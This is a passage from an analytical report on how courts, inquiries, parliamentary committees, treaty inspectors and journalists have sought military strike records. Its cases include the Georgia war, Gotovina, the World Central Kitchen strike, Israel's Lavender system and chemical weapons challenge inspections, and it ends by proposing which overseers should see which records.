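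Russia's duty to investigate deaths still covered the days of fighting, as Germany's did in the Hanan case a few weeks later. The judges found that Russia's investigations had not been prompt, effective or independent. The court could therefore rule against Russia for failing to investigate its own strikes, even though it had no power to examine the strikes itself.

Verfassungsblog (2021), a forum for legal commentary, criticises the judges for giving Russia's refusal so little prominence. In a 2014 case about the mass expulsion of Georgians from Russia, they had put a similar breach at the top of their rulings. Russia had withheld official circulars as secret, and the court drew an adverse inference. It treated the refusal as a strong reason to believe Georgia's account of what the circulars ordered, which other evidence supported. The 2021 judgment contains no comparable conclusion about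 the combat reports.

The court has since taken a broader view of jurisdiction. In July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, it held Russia answerable under the convention for military attacks in Ukraine up to September 2022, including those during active fighting. A state that withholds its strike records can no longer count on the 2021 ruling to make them irrelevant.

### When silence counts as evidence

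The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, dealt with both sides of this problem in its first case. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines or investigate on Albania's coast. In its 1949 judgment the court held that a state in this position may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, as long as the conclusion leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so the judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge.

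Britain also withheld evidence in Corfu Channel. The judges asked for the naval orders behind the ships' voyage, which might have shown whether the passage was meant as a provocation, but Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges said they could not draw any conclusion from this refusal that differed from what the actual events supported. The case is therefore a poor precedent for treating a withheld file as proof of wrongdoing. In both halves of the case, the judges relied on other evidence of a state's conduct.

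When a court draws an inference against a state for withholding records, the judgment falls on the government that chose to withhold them. Gotovina was in custody in The Hague from late 2005, before the prosecutors asked for the artillery documents, and he had no power to open Croatia's archives. Convicting him because Croatia withheld the documents would have punished him for other people's decision and relieved the prosecutors of the burden of proving guilt. It would be different if prosecutors proved that the accused had ordered a diary burned, because that would be evidence of his own conduct.

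An earlier case before the same tribunal shows how wrong it could be to infer that a closed archive would incriminate the accused. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia, and Croatia under Tuđman resisted requests for documents about the war there. In 2000 the trial judges sentenced him to 45 years. After Tuđman's death a new Croatian government opened the archives, and Blaškić's lawyers used some of the papers in his appeal. In 2004 the appeal judges overturned most of his convictions and reduced the sentence to nine years.

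### The rules on secrets in criminal trials

The Blaškić case also produced the main early ruling on military secrets in an international criminal court. In October 1997, the tribunal's appeal judges decided the extent of Croatia's duty to hand over files.

- The tribunal could issue binding orders to states. It could not threaten a minister or an officer with penalties over documents that they held in their official role.
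- A request had to name specific documents, explain why they mattered, avoid being unduly burdensome and allow enough time.
- A state could not keep a document back merely by invoking national security. If necessary, a single judge could read it in a closed hearing without the defence, and the state could black out irrelevant passages.
- In exceptional cases, a state acting in good faith could withhold a document that was highly sensitive and not very relevant. The responsible minister had to sign a statement that he had personally examined it and explain the reasons.
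- If a state disobeyed, the judges could make a formal finding and report it to the Security Council. Any sanction was for the Council to decide.

This is much tougher on governments than the American test from the Reynolds case. The 1997 ruling led to the tribunal's rule on orders to states, which the prosecutors used against Croatia in 2008. The rule was of limited use to them because Croatia never argued that the artillery records were too secret to release.

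The states that founded the International Criminal Court gave themselves more protection. Article 72 of its statute applies when a state believes that disclosure would harm its national security. The state must first seek a compromise with the prosecutor, the defence or the judges. They might narrow the request, find another source, or agree on a summary, a redacted copy or a closed hearing. If that fails, the state must explain why it refuses to disclose the evidence, unless the explanation would be too sensitive. The judges then decide whether the evidence is relevant and necessary to establish guilt or innocence, and can hold further consultations in private.

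If a member state keeps refusing a formal request for cooperation, the judges can't order it to open the file. They can find that it has failed in its duties and refer the matter to the assembly of member states, or to the Security Council if the Council brought the situation to the court. A state outside the court, such as Israel in the Gaza investigation, has no general duty to cooperate.

Article 72 also lets the judges at trial draw whatever inference is "appropriate" about the existence of a fact. Another article of the statute keeps the burden of proof on the prosecutor throughout, which guards against the kind of inference that would have been unfair to Blaškić. The power is therefore most useful to the defence. If a state withholds a record that might clear an officer, the judges can treat the point as unproven or assume that it favours the officer.

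Article 73 adds a form of originator control, under which a member state that holds another government's secrets must ask for that government's consent before releasing them. If the other government has also joined the court, it must either consent or settle the matter with the court. Otherwise, it can refuse.

### A targeting log in two courtrooms

In *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, Wells (2025) expects drones and military AI to produce far more potential evidence of war crimes but also to make armed forces less willing to share it. One reason is that if nobody can tell which piece of data led a program to its recommendation, officials may decide that every piece could be valuable to an enemy and deserves protection. Wells also doubts that states share such material out of devotion to justice.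 NATO governments gave the Yugoslavia tribunal evidence against Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, only once they saw him as an obstacle to a peace settlement.

Suppose the warehouse in the invented example turned out to hold grain, and the strike killed a family next door. An outside body holds the hash of the decision log, but the armed force refuses to release the log itself, saying that the warnings would reveal how its ranking program works and that the satellite image came from an ally.

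If the family's relatives sued the state before the European Court of Human Rights, the state could not plausibly claim that nobody had made a record, because the hash would show that one existed. The prosecutors in The Hague could not settle that question for Croatia's artillery records. The judges could ask to see only the warning field and have it checked against the hash. If the state refused even that, they could find a breach of Article 38. They could also infer that the program had warned about the age of the image, if other evidence supported this, such as commercial satellite pictures of grain lorries at the gate.

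If the colonel were tried at the International Criminal Court instead, the judges would try to negotiate a closed reading of the warning under Article 72, and would need the ally's agreement for the image. If they got neither, they could refer the state for failing to cooperate, but they could not assume that the colonel had known of the warning. In the invented log, the warning appeared on the analyst's screen and nobody opened it, so judges who took the missing field as proof against the colonel would have convicted him over a warning he may never have received.

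## International missions: Gaza strikes and the chemical weapons inspection model

Investigators who travel to a conflict usually see only what the host government agrees to show them, whereas an international court can at least record in a judgment that a state withheld its files. After Israeli forces killed seven aid workers in 2024, Israel showed an Australian adviser a good deal, but it refused to cooperate with a UN commission examining the same war. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to admit inspectors even when they would rather keep them out, though no member has yet asked for such an inspection.

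### What an invited adviser could examine

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli forces hit three vehicles of World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, within about four minutes. The dead included an Australian, Zomi Frankcom. Her government sent Mark Binskin, a former chief of the Australian Defence Force, to assess how Israel had investigated the attack. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, published his findings that August in the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). Binskin "had no investigative powers", and everyone who met him did so voluntarily, but he wrote that the Israeli military had granted all his requests during his visit in May.

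| Material | What Binskin's public report says about access |
|---|---|
| Military officials | He met the head of the fact-finding team, the chief of staff and the Military Advocate General. The report mentions no interview with the drone operators or the officers who directed the strikes |
| Outsiders | He spoke to the charity, its security contractor and officials from other countries whose citizens died |
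| Drone video | He watched 90 minutes, unedited |
| Audio | The video had none |
| Operations order and the convoy's movement plan | The report describes both but doesn't say whether he read them |
| Evidence and legal advice behind any decision to prosecute | He did not have full access |
| New internal procedures | He got a briefing, with few details |

The unedited video was the most valuable item. On 4 April the military had shown foreign officials a clip of about five minutes, which left out the strikes and was so grainy that they could not follow how anyone had identified a target. Binskin, who had long experience with such footage, thought the editing and transmission had degraded it, probably by accident. The full recording confirmed that the drone operators had seen a clearer picture. Binskin could compare the two versions within weeks, whereas Dutch prosecutors in the Hawija case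 never learned that their video was an edited compilation.

The missing sound left a gap at the most important point, the brigade staff's decision to attack. Gunmen had travelled with the aid trucks, and brigade staff took them for Hamas fighters. The staff asked to attack the escort vehicles outside a warehouse, but higher command refused because the trucks were too close. The division commander then directed that there be no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. When the charity's vehicles drove off, brigade staff decided the situation had changed and attacked, although any strike in that zone needed the division commander's approval. The military did not tell Binskin how the commander had given the direction, or whether it counted as a formal order. A recording or a time-stamped log entry could show whether the staff disobeyed a clear instruction or interpreted a vague one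 loosely, which silent video cannot show.

Binskin concluded that the attack "was not knowingly or deliberately directed against the WCK". The plan for the convoy had not reached the brigade, and a drone operator had mistaken an object in a driver's hand for a gun. The first strike probably killed one person. The attack team then hit the second and third vehicles without identifying them again, which broke the military's rules and led to the other six deaths.

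The Australian Greens' *Binskin's report whitewashes Israeli attack on World Central Kitchen aid workers* (2024) objects that findings based on voluntary meetings can't replace an independent war crimes investigation. The party is right about the limits of his powers, but "whitewash" is too strong. Binskin criticised the military's public statement for omitting the failure to pass on the convoy's plan, and he saw the video the brigade had used. His finding of mistaken identity is therefore fairly solid, but his finding on intent is weaker because it depends more on what the military's investigator told him.

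This level of access would be hard to repeat, because several friendly governments had lost citizens and wanted answers. Few Palestinian families could count on that kind of pressure. The case is also not evidence about AI, since staff had identified the gunmen as Hamas from the drone video alone, according to the military's investigator.

### Lavender and Gospel

Two other Israeli systems are central to the dispute about AI in Gaza. Gospel proposes sites such as tunnels and rocket stores as targets, and Lavender reportedly helps to identify people. Israel has publicised Gospel, and the military said it identified enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). In November 2023 the military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff,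 said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

Most other details come from people who won't give their names, partly because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. The table compares their testimony with a statement that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sent to the Guardian. The testimony comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an account of it by Ynetnews, and a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald.

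| Question | Press testimony | Official statement | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | A score for how likely a person is to belong to a militant group | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and no AI system predicts who is a terrorist | The program's saved outputs |
| How often is it wrong? | About one time in ten | No figure | The sample that the unit checked, with the evidence on each person |
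| How long does a check take? | About 20 seconds in one account, three minutes to five hours in another | Analysts must examine each target independently; no minimum time | The times when analysts opened and approved each entry |
| How much other evidence must there be? | Two pieces of human intelligence at first, then one, and sometimes none | Analysts must verify that each target meets the legal definition | The sources attached to each approval |

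The two sides directly contradict each other only in the first row. In the last two rows, both could be right, because the official statement describes the rules and the sources describe what soldiers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two accounts of review times may also both be accurate, if they describe different units or weeks. A log would show how review times varied and how often short reviews ended in a strike.

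The error rate is harder to interpret. Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. If this means that nine out of ten people it marked belonged to a militant group, 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked did not. But "accuracy" can also mean the share of all people that a program classifies correctly. Suppose that one adult in 50 is a fighter and the program correctly classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians. Out of 100,000 adults, it would mark 1,800 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so about 84 per cent of the people on its list would be civilians. The press accounts suggest the first meaning, but confirming it would require the unit's own sample.

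Even the sample might not be enough, because somebody had to decide who counted as a militant. One soldier told the Post that colleagues worried about attacking people who were no longer active. If the checkers used the same outdated files as the program, they would have repeated its mistakes.

Some of the evidence may never have reached the senior commanders. Former officials told the Post that the reports commanders received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew which findings came from an algorithm. An overseer who obtained only the commanders' files therefore couldn't tell how many strikes began with Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, similarly concludes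 that outsiders can't fully judge the reports in this dispute unless the military opens its systems.

### The UN commission and the International Criminal Court

The UN Human Rights Council created a commission of inquiry on Israel and the Palestinian territories in 2021. Israel considers the commission biased, refused its requests for information and did not let its members into Israel or the territories. The commission collected evidence from outside through interviews, satellite images and published video. In September 2025 it concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejects. The commission could draw on officials' statements and the pattern of destruction, but not on target folders or approval times.

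The commission had an unusually strong legal argument for entry. In January 2024, in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to preserve evidence related to the allegations. In May it ordered Israel to give UN investigators of those allegations unimpeded access to the Gaza Strip. Full compliance would have let them visit bomb sites and hospitals, but not the Israeli bases that hold the strike records, because the order on access covers only Gaza. The January order might well cover some decision logs, but no outside inspector can check whether the military has kept them.

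The International Criminal Court's prosecutor opened an investigation in 2021. Israel is not a member and disputes the court's jurisdiction. When the prosecutor requested arrest warrants in May 2024, he listed as evidence interviews with survivors and witnesses, authenticated video, photographs and sound recordings, satellite images, and public statements. The list did not include Israeli targeting records. In November the judges issued warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Much of that case concerns the blocking of food and other supplies, which prosecutors can document without a targeting log, but a case about Lavender would be much harder to build without access to such records.

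### What Israel's own overseers can demand

Israeli institutions have far better legal access than any foreign body. The military's Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, the team that investigated the World Central Kitchen strike, is separate from the chain of command, and every soldier must cooperate with it. According to DFAT, it reported within 72 hours, before it had spoken to the charity. The chief of staff then dismissed two officers and reprimanded three who were more senior. But the team reports to the chief of staff and the Military Advocate General, both part of the military, and the public gets a summary.

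The Military Advocate General can order a criminal investigation. Military police must collect new evidence for it because they can't use the fact-finding report. Investigators in Australia also had to collect new evidence after the Brereton inquiry. The Military Advocate General doesn't have to follow commanders' orders on legal matters, and the attorney general and the Supreme Court can review the office's decisions. But the office also advises the military on the law of targeting, so it may have to judge a strike that followed its own advice.

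The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, is outside the military and can require it to hand over documents. That power would suit questions about systems, such as how the unit tested Lavender. The Comptroller cannot prosecute anyone, and a parliamentary committee can keep parts of a report secret for security reasons. The Comptroller's access can also be interrupted in wartime, as in June 2024, when the Supreme Court temporarily halted the audit of the army's and the security service's failures on 7 October 2023.

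Israel's Supreme Court hears petitions against the state and can read secret evidence in a closed hearing. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, it required thorough and independent investigations after attacks on civilians suspected of taking part in hostilities. The court also helped bring about an inquiry into a 2002 air strike in Gaza that killed a Hamas commander, Salah Shehadeh, and at least 13 civilians. A retired judge led the inquiry with two former security officials. Their 2011 report blamed faulty intelligence for the scale of the harm and found no grounds for a criminal case. A nine-year delay is too long for an overseer who wants to rerun a model or question an analyst about work that took twenty seconds.

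### A permanent commission that needs consent

DFAT records that World Central Kitchen had asked for an impartial international investigation. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission already exists for this purpose. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I created it, and its 15 independent members can investigate serious violations of the law of war.

States can accept the commission's authority in advance, and more than 70 have done so. If two of them go to war, either can request an inquiry without further consent from the other. Otherwise the commission needs the consent of the parties for each case. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol. In October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The charity asked the commission to investigate, and the commission offered its services to the American and Afghan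 governments, but neither agreed.

The commission's first investigation came 26 years after its members took office, when an international monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine invited it in 2017 to examine an explosion that had killed a paramedic. The commission also can't publish its findings on a conflict unless all the parties ask it to, so a state could admit it and then keep an unfavorable report secret.

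### How a challenge inspection would work

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, and that member "shall permit" it. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires 31 votes, three-quarters of all Council members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

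The procedure is in an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

1. The requesting state names the site and draws a boundary around it. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.
2. Within 12 hours of that arrival, the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The team takes over when it reaches the boundary.
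3. The two sides negotiate the boundary. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's version applies, but it should include the whole area in the request.
4. The state must let the team inside no later than 108 hours after it arrived in the country. Staff brief the inspectors and point out what they consider sensitive, and the inspectors write a plan.
5. The two sides then negotiate "managed access", which lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present.
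6. Where there are many sensitive buildings or rooms, the state can ask the inspectors to choose a set number of them. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
7. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more.

Even after covering a machine, the state must allow inspectors "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, and it can't use national security to hide a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the state gave. Binskin's hosts had none of these duties, so he could only thank them for their help or complain.

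Inspectors' access under a treaty also depends on a government's consent, but governments give it when they join, before anyone knows which of them will come under suspicion. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but never ratified it.

### Nearly thirty years without a request

Nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, confirmed in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, reported in 2026 that this was still the case. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first years but never requested a challenge inspection.

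Governments have preferred gentler methods than inspection. In March 2026 five European countries that had accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny sent it a request for clarification under Article IX. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that Russia replied eight days later and that France followed up with a letter in May. An inspection might have achieved little. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum told Meduza that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the poison and could easily remove the traces before inspectors came. An inspection that found nothing would also help a guilty state claim innocence.

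Practical problems have also built up at the OPCW. As of May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports or border crossings where inspectors may enter. In November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

The power to inspect may still deter some violations, just as a right to open decision logs might influence officers even if nobody used it. But there is no record of a state opening a sensitive site to inspectors under these rules, so managed access, though carefully designed, is untested in a real dispute. The OPCW's experience comes from exercises and from missions it arranged case by case, in Syria and elsewhere.

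### From buildings to data

Several of these techniques would work well on a strike record. A laboratory can report only whether a banned chemical is present, and inspectors could use a log to answer similar yes-or-no questions, such as whether the program showed a warning or whether approval came before the weapon's release. They could open one field of a record and check it against a hash, much like lifting part of a shroud. They could also draw records at random, as they would choose rooms. Admitting a single inspector is a form of closed inspection.

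Logging off the computers would not work in an inquiry into Lavender, however, because the computer holds the evidence. In a chemical plant the computers are mostly incidental, and inspectors can still test the pipes with the screens off. The chemical weapons treaty also protects only information unrelated to chemical weapons, and a targeting log contains much less information that is unrelated to the inquiry. An informant's name is a real secret, but an overseer may need to know whether the "two sources" behind a target were the same man.

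Time is a bigger problem, because a state that uses every deadline can keep inspectors out for at least 120 hours after it learns of the request (12 hours before they land and 108 afterwards). A contaminated factory is hard to clean in five days, although Blum's point suggests that a small laboratory is not. A technician can delete a database in minutes, as the loss of data from the British special forces server showed. Watching the gates would not help either, because the rules exempt private cars and people leaving on foot from inspection, so someone could carry the records out on a memory stick. An inspectorate for data would therefore need to hold hashes of the records before any dispute began, along the lines of the glass-box proposal.

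Inspectors at a factory can also walk around the building and count the doors. The nearest equivalent for strike records would be comparing them with the list of munitions used.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026), a short study of 31 arms control agreements, offers some support for having an international body inspect targeting logs. It found that institutions created by treaty or brought in from outside carry out 9 of the 13 types of challenge inspection in those agreements, although they run only about a fifth of all the inspection arrangements. But these institutions tend to get access to whole areas, while states that inspect each other directly get a closer look at particular items. Reading a targeting log is more like the second kind of work. An international inspectorate would therefore need a depth of access that states have mostly granted to each other, which is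 a reason to doubt that they would accept it soon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's legal duties would be easier to apply to military AI decision logs than its physical inspection methods. A national law or a new agreement could require a state to offer an alternative whenever it withholds a field in a log, forbid it to use secrecy to hide a violation, and require inspectors to publish how well it cooperated.

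### The autonomous weapons talks

The obvious place for such an agreement would be the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned during the November conference that states had to act to preserve human control over the use of force. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and they could not agree to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

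The conference instead told governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not create legal obligations, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026). That wording settles how states will negotiate but doesn't commit anyone to keep records, make decisions traceable or admit inspectors. The 11 guiding principles that the members adopted in 2019 call for accountability and a responsible chain of command but don't mention logs or inspections.

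Some delegations have argued that autonomous weapons should be traceable, meaning that someone can later reconstruct what the weapon did and why. A traceability rule would help ensure that a record exists, but it would not determine who may read it. Supporters of a political declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 outside the UN talks, undertake to make their methods and documentation auditable by "relevant defense personnel", which leaves out parliaments, courts and foreign inspectors.

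The Geneva talks are also limited to autonomous weapons, and even critics of Lavender and Gospel describe them as decision-support systems. Unless governments widen the scope of the talks, an agreement with a strong inspection clause would still leave those systems' records closed.

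## Which body should see which records, and on what conditions

The table compares thirteen attempts to obtain the records of a military operation. Besides the cases above, it includes a parliamentary committee's attempt to get papers about a British drone strike in Syria and a journalist's request for the American military's files on civilian casualties.

| Case | Record sought | Who held it | Who asked, and with what power | Result | Point of failure |
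|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school, 2026 | Investigation and supporting documents | US Central Command | Members of Congress, by letter and a proposed spending limit | Unreleased in late November | Withheld |
| Hawija, 2015 | Video of the damage | Dutch defence ministry | A commission that could only ask | Ministry found it after the main report | Lost in the archive |
| British raids in Afghanistan | Data on a server | Special forces headquarters | Military police, with powers of search | Contractor erased data; a later inquiry seized back-ups | Deleted |
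| Australian killings in Afghanistan | Files and testimony | Soldiers and the defence force | Inspector-General's inquiry, which could compel answers | Credible information on 39 killings | None in access, though some reports were false |
| B-29 crash, 1948 | Accident report | US Air Force | A trial judge, by order | Supreme Court accepted the refusal | Withheld |
| Hull, 2003 | Cockpit video and rules of engagement | British ministry and US forces | A coroner, without power over the Americans | Coroner saw the video but not the rules | Controlled by an ally |
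| Kunduz, 2009 | Radio traffic, video and reports | German ministry and NATO | Prosecutor and parliament, with compulsory powers | Broad access | Seen, but no charge |
| Operation Storm, 1995 | Artillery orders and diaries | Croatia | UN tribunal, which could issue binding orders | Some papers found, no order | Never made or lost |
| Georgia war, 2008 | Combat reports | Russia | European Court of Human Rights, under a treaty duty | Refused | Withheld |
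| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Video and legal file | Israeli military | Australian adviser, without powers | Unedited, silent video; part of the file | Partly withheld |
| Gaza war | Information on the conduct of the war | Israel | UN commission, without power to compel | Refused | Withheld |
| Reyaad Khan, Syria, 2015 | Advice to ministers | British government | Parliamentary committee, within limits set by the Prime Minister | Refused | Withheld |
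| US air war, 2014–18 | Casualty assessments | Pentagon | Journalist, under freedom-of-information law | 1,311 of at least 2,866 by late 2021 | Seen, but no discipline |

In nearly all of these cases the organisation under examination kept the records, and it usually searched them for the overseer. Otherwise the failures have little in common and need different remedies. A stronger right of access might have helped in the five cases of outright withholding, but it could not have restored the erased server or shown whether a Croatian gunner ever kept a diary. In those two cases, someone outside the organisation would have needed a copy early on. For the American rules of engagement, Britain needed an agreement with the United States before the war.

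Legal powers did not reliably determine who saw which records. The Australian adviser in Israel had no such powers but watched 90 minutes of unedited video, while British military police, who had powers of search, lost a server. Timing and political pressure explained much of the difference. The thirteen cases also can't show how often access fails in general, because most became known only after something had gone wrong.

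### Papers refused to a committee with clearances

On 21 August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. It was Britain's first such strike outside a military campaign. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, decided to investigate. Its nine members come from both houses of parliament, are subject to the Official Secrets Act and routinely read highly classified material, so the government could hardly argue that they lacked clearance.

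The Prime Minister, David Cameron, set the scope of the inquiry instead. He had to approve it because the strike was part of a continuing operation, and he limited it to the threat that Khan posed. He also excluded two American strikes that killed British citizens, because the United States had made those decisions. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017) lists what the members received: an oral briefing, two assessments by the security service MI5, and 25 of the intelligence reports behind those assessments. The members also asked for papers on targeting procedures and expected harm to bystanders, and for the advice to ministers, above all a submission of 1 April 2015 to the Foreign Secretary. The government refused both requests as outside the scope.

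Officials assured the committee that MI5's March assessment contained all the information in the April submission. That may be true, but the members could not check. They wrote that "Oversight and scrutiny depend on primary evidence", and the two assessments they read support this. In March, government analysts had commented that killing only Khan, or only his associate Junaid Hussain, would not significantly disrupt their attack planning. The July review no longer linked the two men in this way, and the committee saw no explanation for the change. Members who had received only the July review, or a summary of it, would not have known that the advice had changed.

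Delay then left the committee no time to contest redactions to its report. It finished the report on 16 December 2016 and normally spends several weeks negotiating which passages to black out. The last requests for redactions arrived on 12 April 2017, and six days later Theresa May, the new Prime Minister, announced an early election. To publish before parliament dissolved, the committee accepted every redaction without argument, and the public version leaves almost the whole chronology of the decision blank.

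The government had promised to reply to the committee's reports within 60 days if it could. *When will the government respond to the Intelligence and Security Committee's report* (Defty, 2019) found no substantive reply after two years. In a written statement, May (2017) quoted the committee's finding that Khan was a very serious threat and praised the committee's regular access to written material, but did not mention the papers her government had refused.

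Clearance was therefore not enough for the members, who also needed the power to set their own scope, a deadline for redactions, and someone other than the Prime Minister to rule on a refusal.

### What 1,311 released files showed

In March 2017 the journalist Azmat Khan began requesting the American military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Officials refused to speed up her requests until lawyers from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press sued in June 2018, according to the committee's *Reporters Committee FOIA litigation fuels Pulitzer Prize-winning New York Times investigation*. Records were still arriving more than three years later. Her *New York Times* article of December 2021, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, drew on more than 5,400 pages. Fewer than 20 such assessments had been public before the article appeared.

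The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. None of the files contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary measure, and only one mentioned a possible breach of the rules of engagement. In many cases the command that approved a strike also examined it. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

The absence of discipline is weaker evidence than it seems. A military spokesman said that an honest mistake made with the best available information is not in itself a reason to punish anyone, and the law of war broadly supports that. The two interviews are harder to defend. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, adds that reviewers never assessed casualties in several towns because they confused them with villages of similar names or said they could not find the place. Azmat Khan visited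 the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted as credible and about three dozen others. Children were killed or injured in 62 per cent of the strikes she examined on the ground, but the military's documents recorded child casualties in 27 per cent. Her sites were not a random sample, so the gap gives reason to doubt the files but can't be used to estimate their error.

The journalists also analysed the assessments together, which officials admitted the military had not done. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon's release. Across a hundred files, this points to a fault that the military could often have reduced, for example by widening the camera's view, though a reviewer who reads a single file might call it bad luck. A researcher had tried a similar analysis for an official study in 2018 and said that almost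 all of his findings were cut.

Public access took nearly five years, which is far too slow to preserve evidence, and the redactions removed some of the most important fields. In the messages from a strike in Mosul on 13 January 2017, the crew typed how many men, women and children they had seen in a building, and the military blacked out the figures. Later in the exchange somebody wrote "looks like children as well". A reader therefore can't tell whether the crew had counted any children before they fired. Some redactions seem pointless. WFDD's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* describes an assessment of a strike during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State. The military blacked out the type of aircraft, although officials had already said it used attack helicopters.

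The reporting did have some effect. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, but according to ProPublica's sources, it had cut most of this work before the war on Iran. Someone with continuing access therefore has to check whether reforms prompted by publicity last.

### An order of access

Each overseer needs different records, and every extra reader adds some risk that secrets will leak. The next table shows one way to divide access. No country has adopted the whole scheme, though most of its parts exist in at least one country.

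| Overseer | What starts access | How soon | Which parts of the trail | In what form | Who settles a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspector | A report of civilian deaths, a random draw, or a strike without a log | Copy within a day; reading at once | All of it, including suppliers' records | Originals, with a right to search and copy | A security-cleared judge, within days |
| Parliamentary committee | A request from a quarter of its members | Notice within a week; papers within 60 days | Approval, advice to ministers, warnings, inspector's findings | Closed inspection, then a public report | A court, after written reasons |
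| Court | A prosecution, lawsuit or inquest | When the judge orders it | Whatever bears on the legal question | Judge reads originals; parties get selected fields or a summary | The judge, subject to appeal |
| International mission | A treaty request, mandate or invitation | Hashes at once; contents after some months | Selected fields | Managed access, checked against the hashes | A treaty body or court, if the state has accepted one |
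| Public and researchers | An information request or a fixed date | Basic facts within 60 days; files within ten years | Case files and statistics | Redacted copies | A court or information tribunal |

The inspector should get access first because evidence can disappear early. In the Loy Bagh case, the British video was already gone when the complaint arrived. An inspector who copies the records within a day can leave most legal arguments for later, because the copy can stay sealed until a judge rules. The inspector also needs to be able to open all the records directly, without having to guess what they contain. The Dutch commission on Hawija had to describe the video it wanted, and officials searched in ways that missed it.

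The inspector could also use this early work to give other overseers an inventory of the records, with dates and locations but no contents, before they read any of them. The Yugoslavia tribunal refused to order Croatia to produce artillery papers partly because nobody could establish that they existed. An inventory from August 1995 might have shown whether many of them existed.

An inspector with this much access must not depend on the minister's goodwill. The American defence secretary can stop an inquiry by the department's inspector general on national-security grounds, and President Trump dismissed the incumbent, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, in January 2025. A fixed term, reports that go to parliament as well as the minister, and a judge who rules on refusals of access would help. Senior judges in Britain already do similar work, reviewing intelligence warrants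 in secret.

A parliamentary committee can wait longer, because it mainly judges policies and ministers. It needs to know the level of civilian harm that ministers allowed, the advice they received and the number of warnings that staff ignored, but it seldom needs an informant's name. The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) reports that members of Congress asked whether AI had helped to make legal determinations in the war. A committee could answer that question from the log without learning how the program works.

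The committee should read original records in a closed inspection, since the Khan inquiry showed how little a member can check from a briefing. The American requests over Minab differ in whether they include such records. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 July demanded the complete and unredacted investigation, an account officers wrote afterwards. The Senate committee's defence bill also demanded the supporting documents. According to The Washington Times (2026), the bill would send them to the armed services committees of both chambers, where members could check the report against them.

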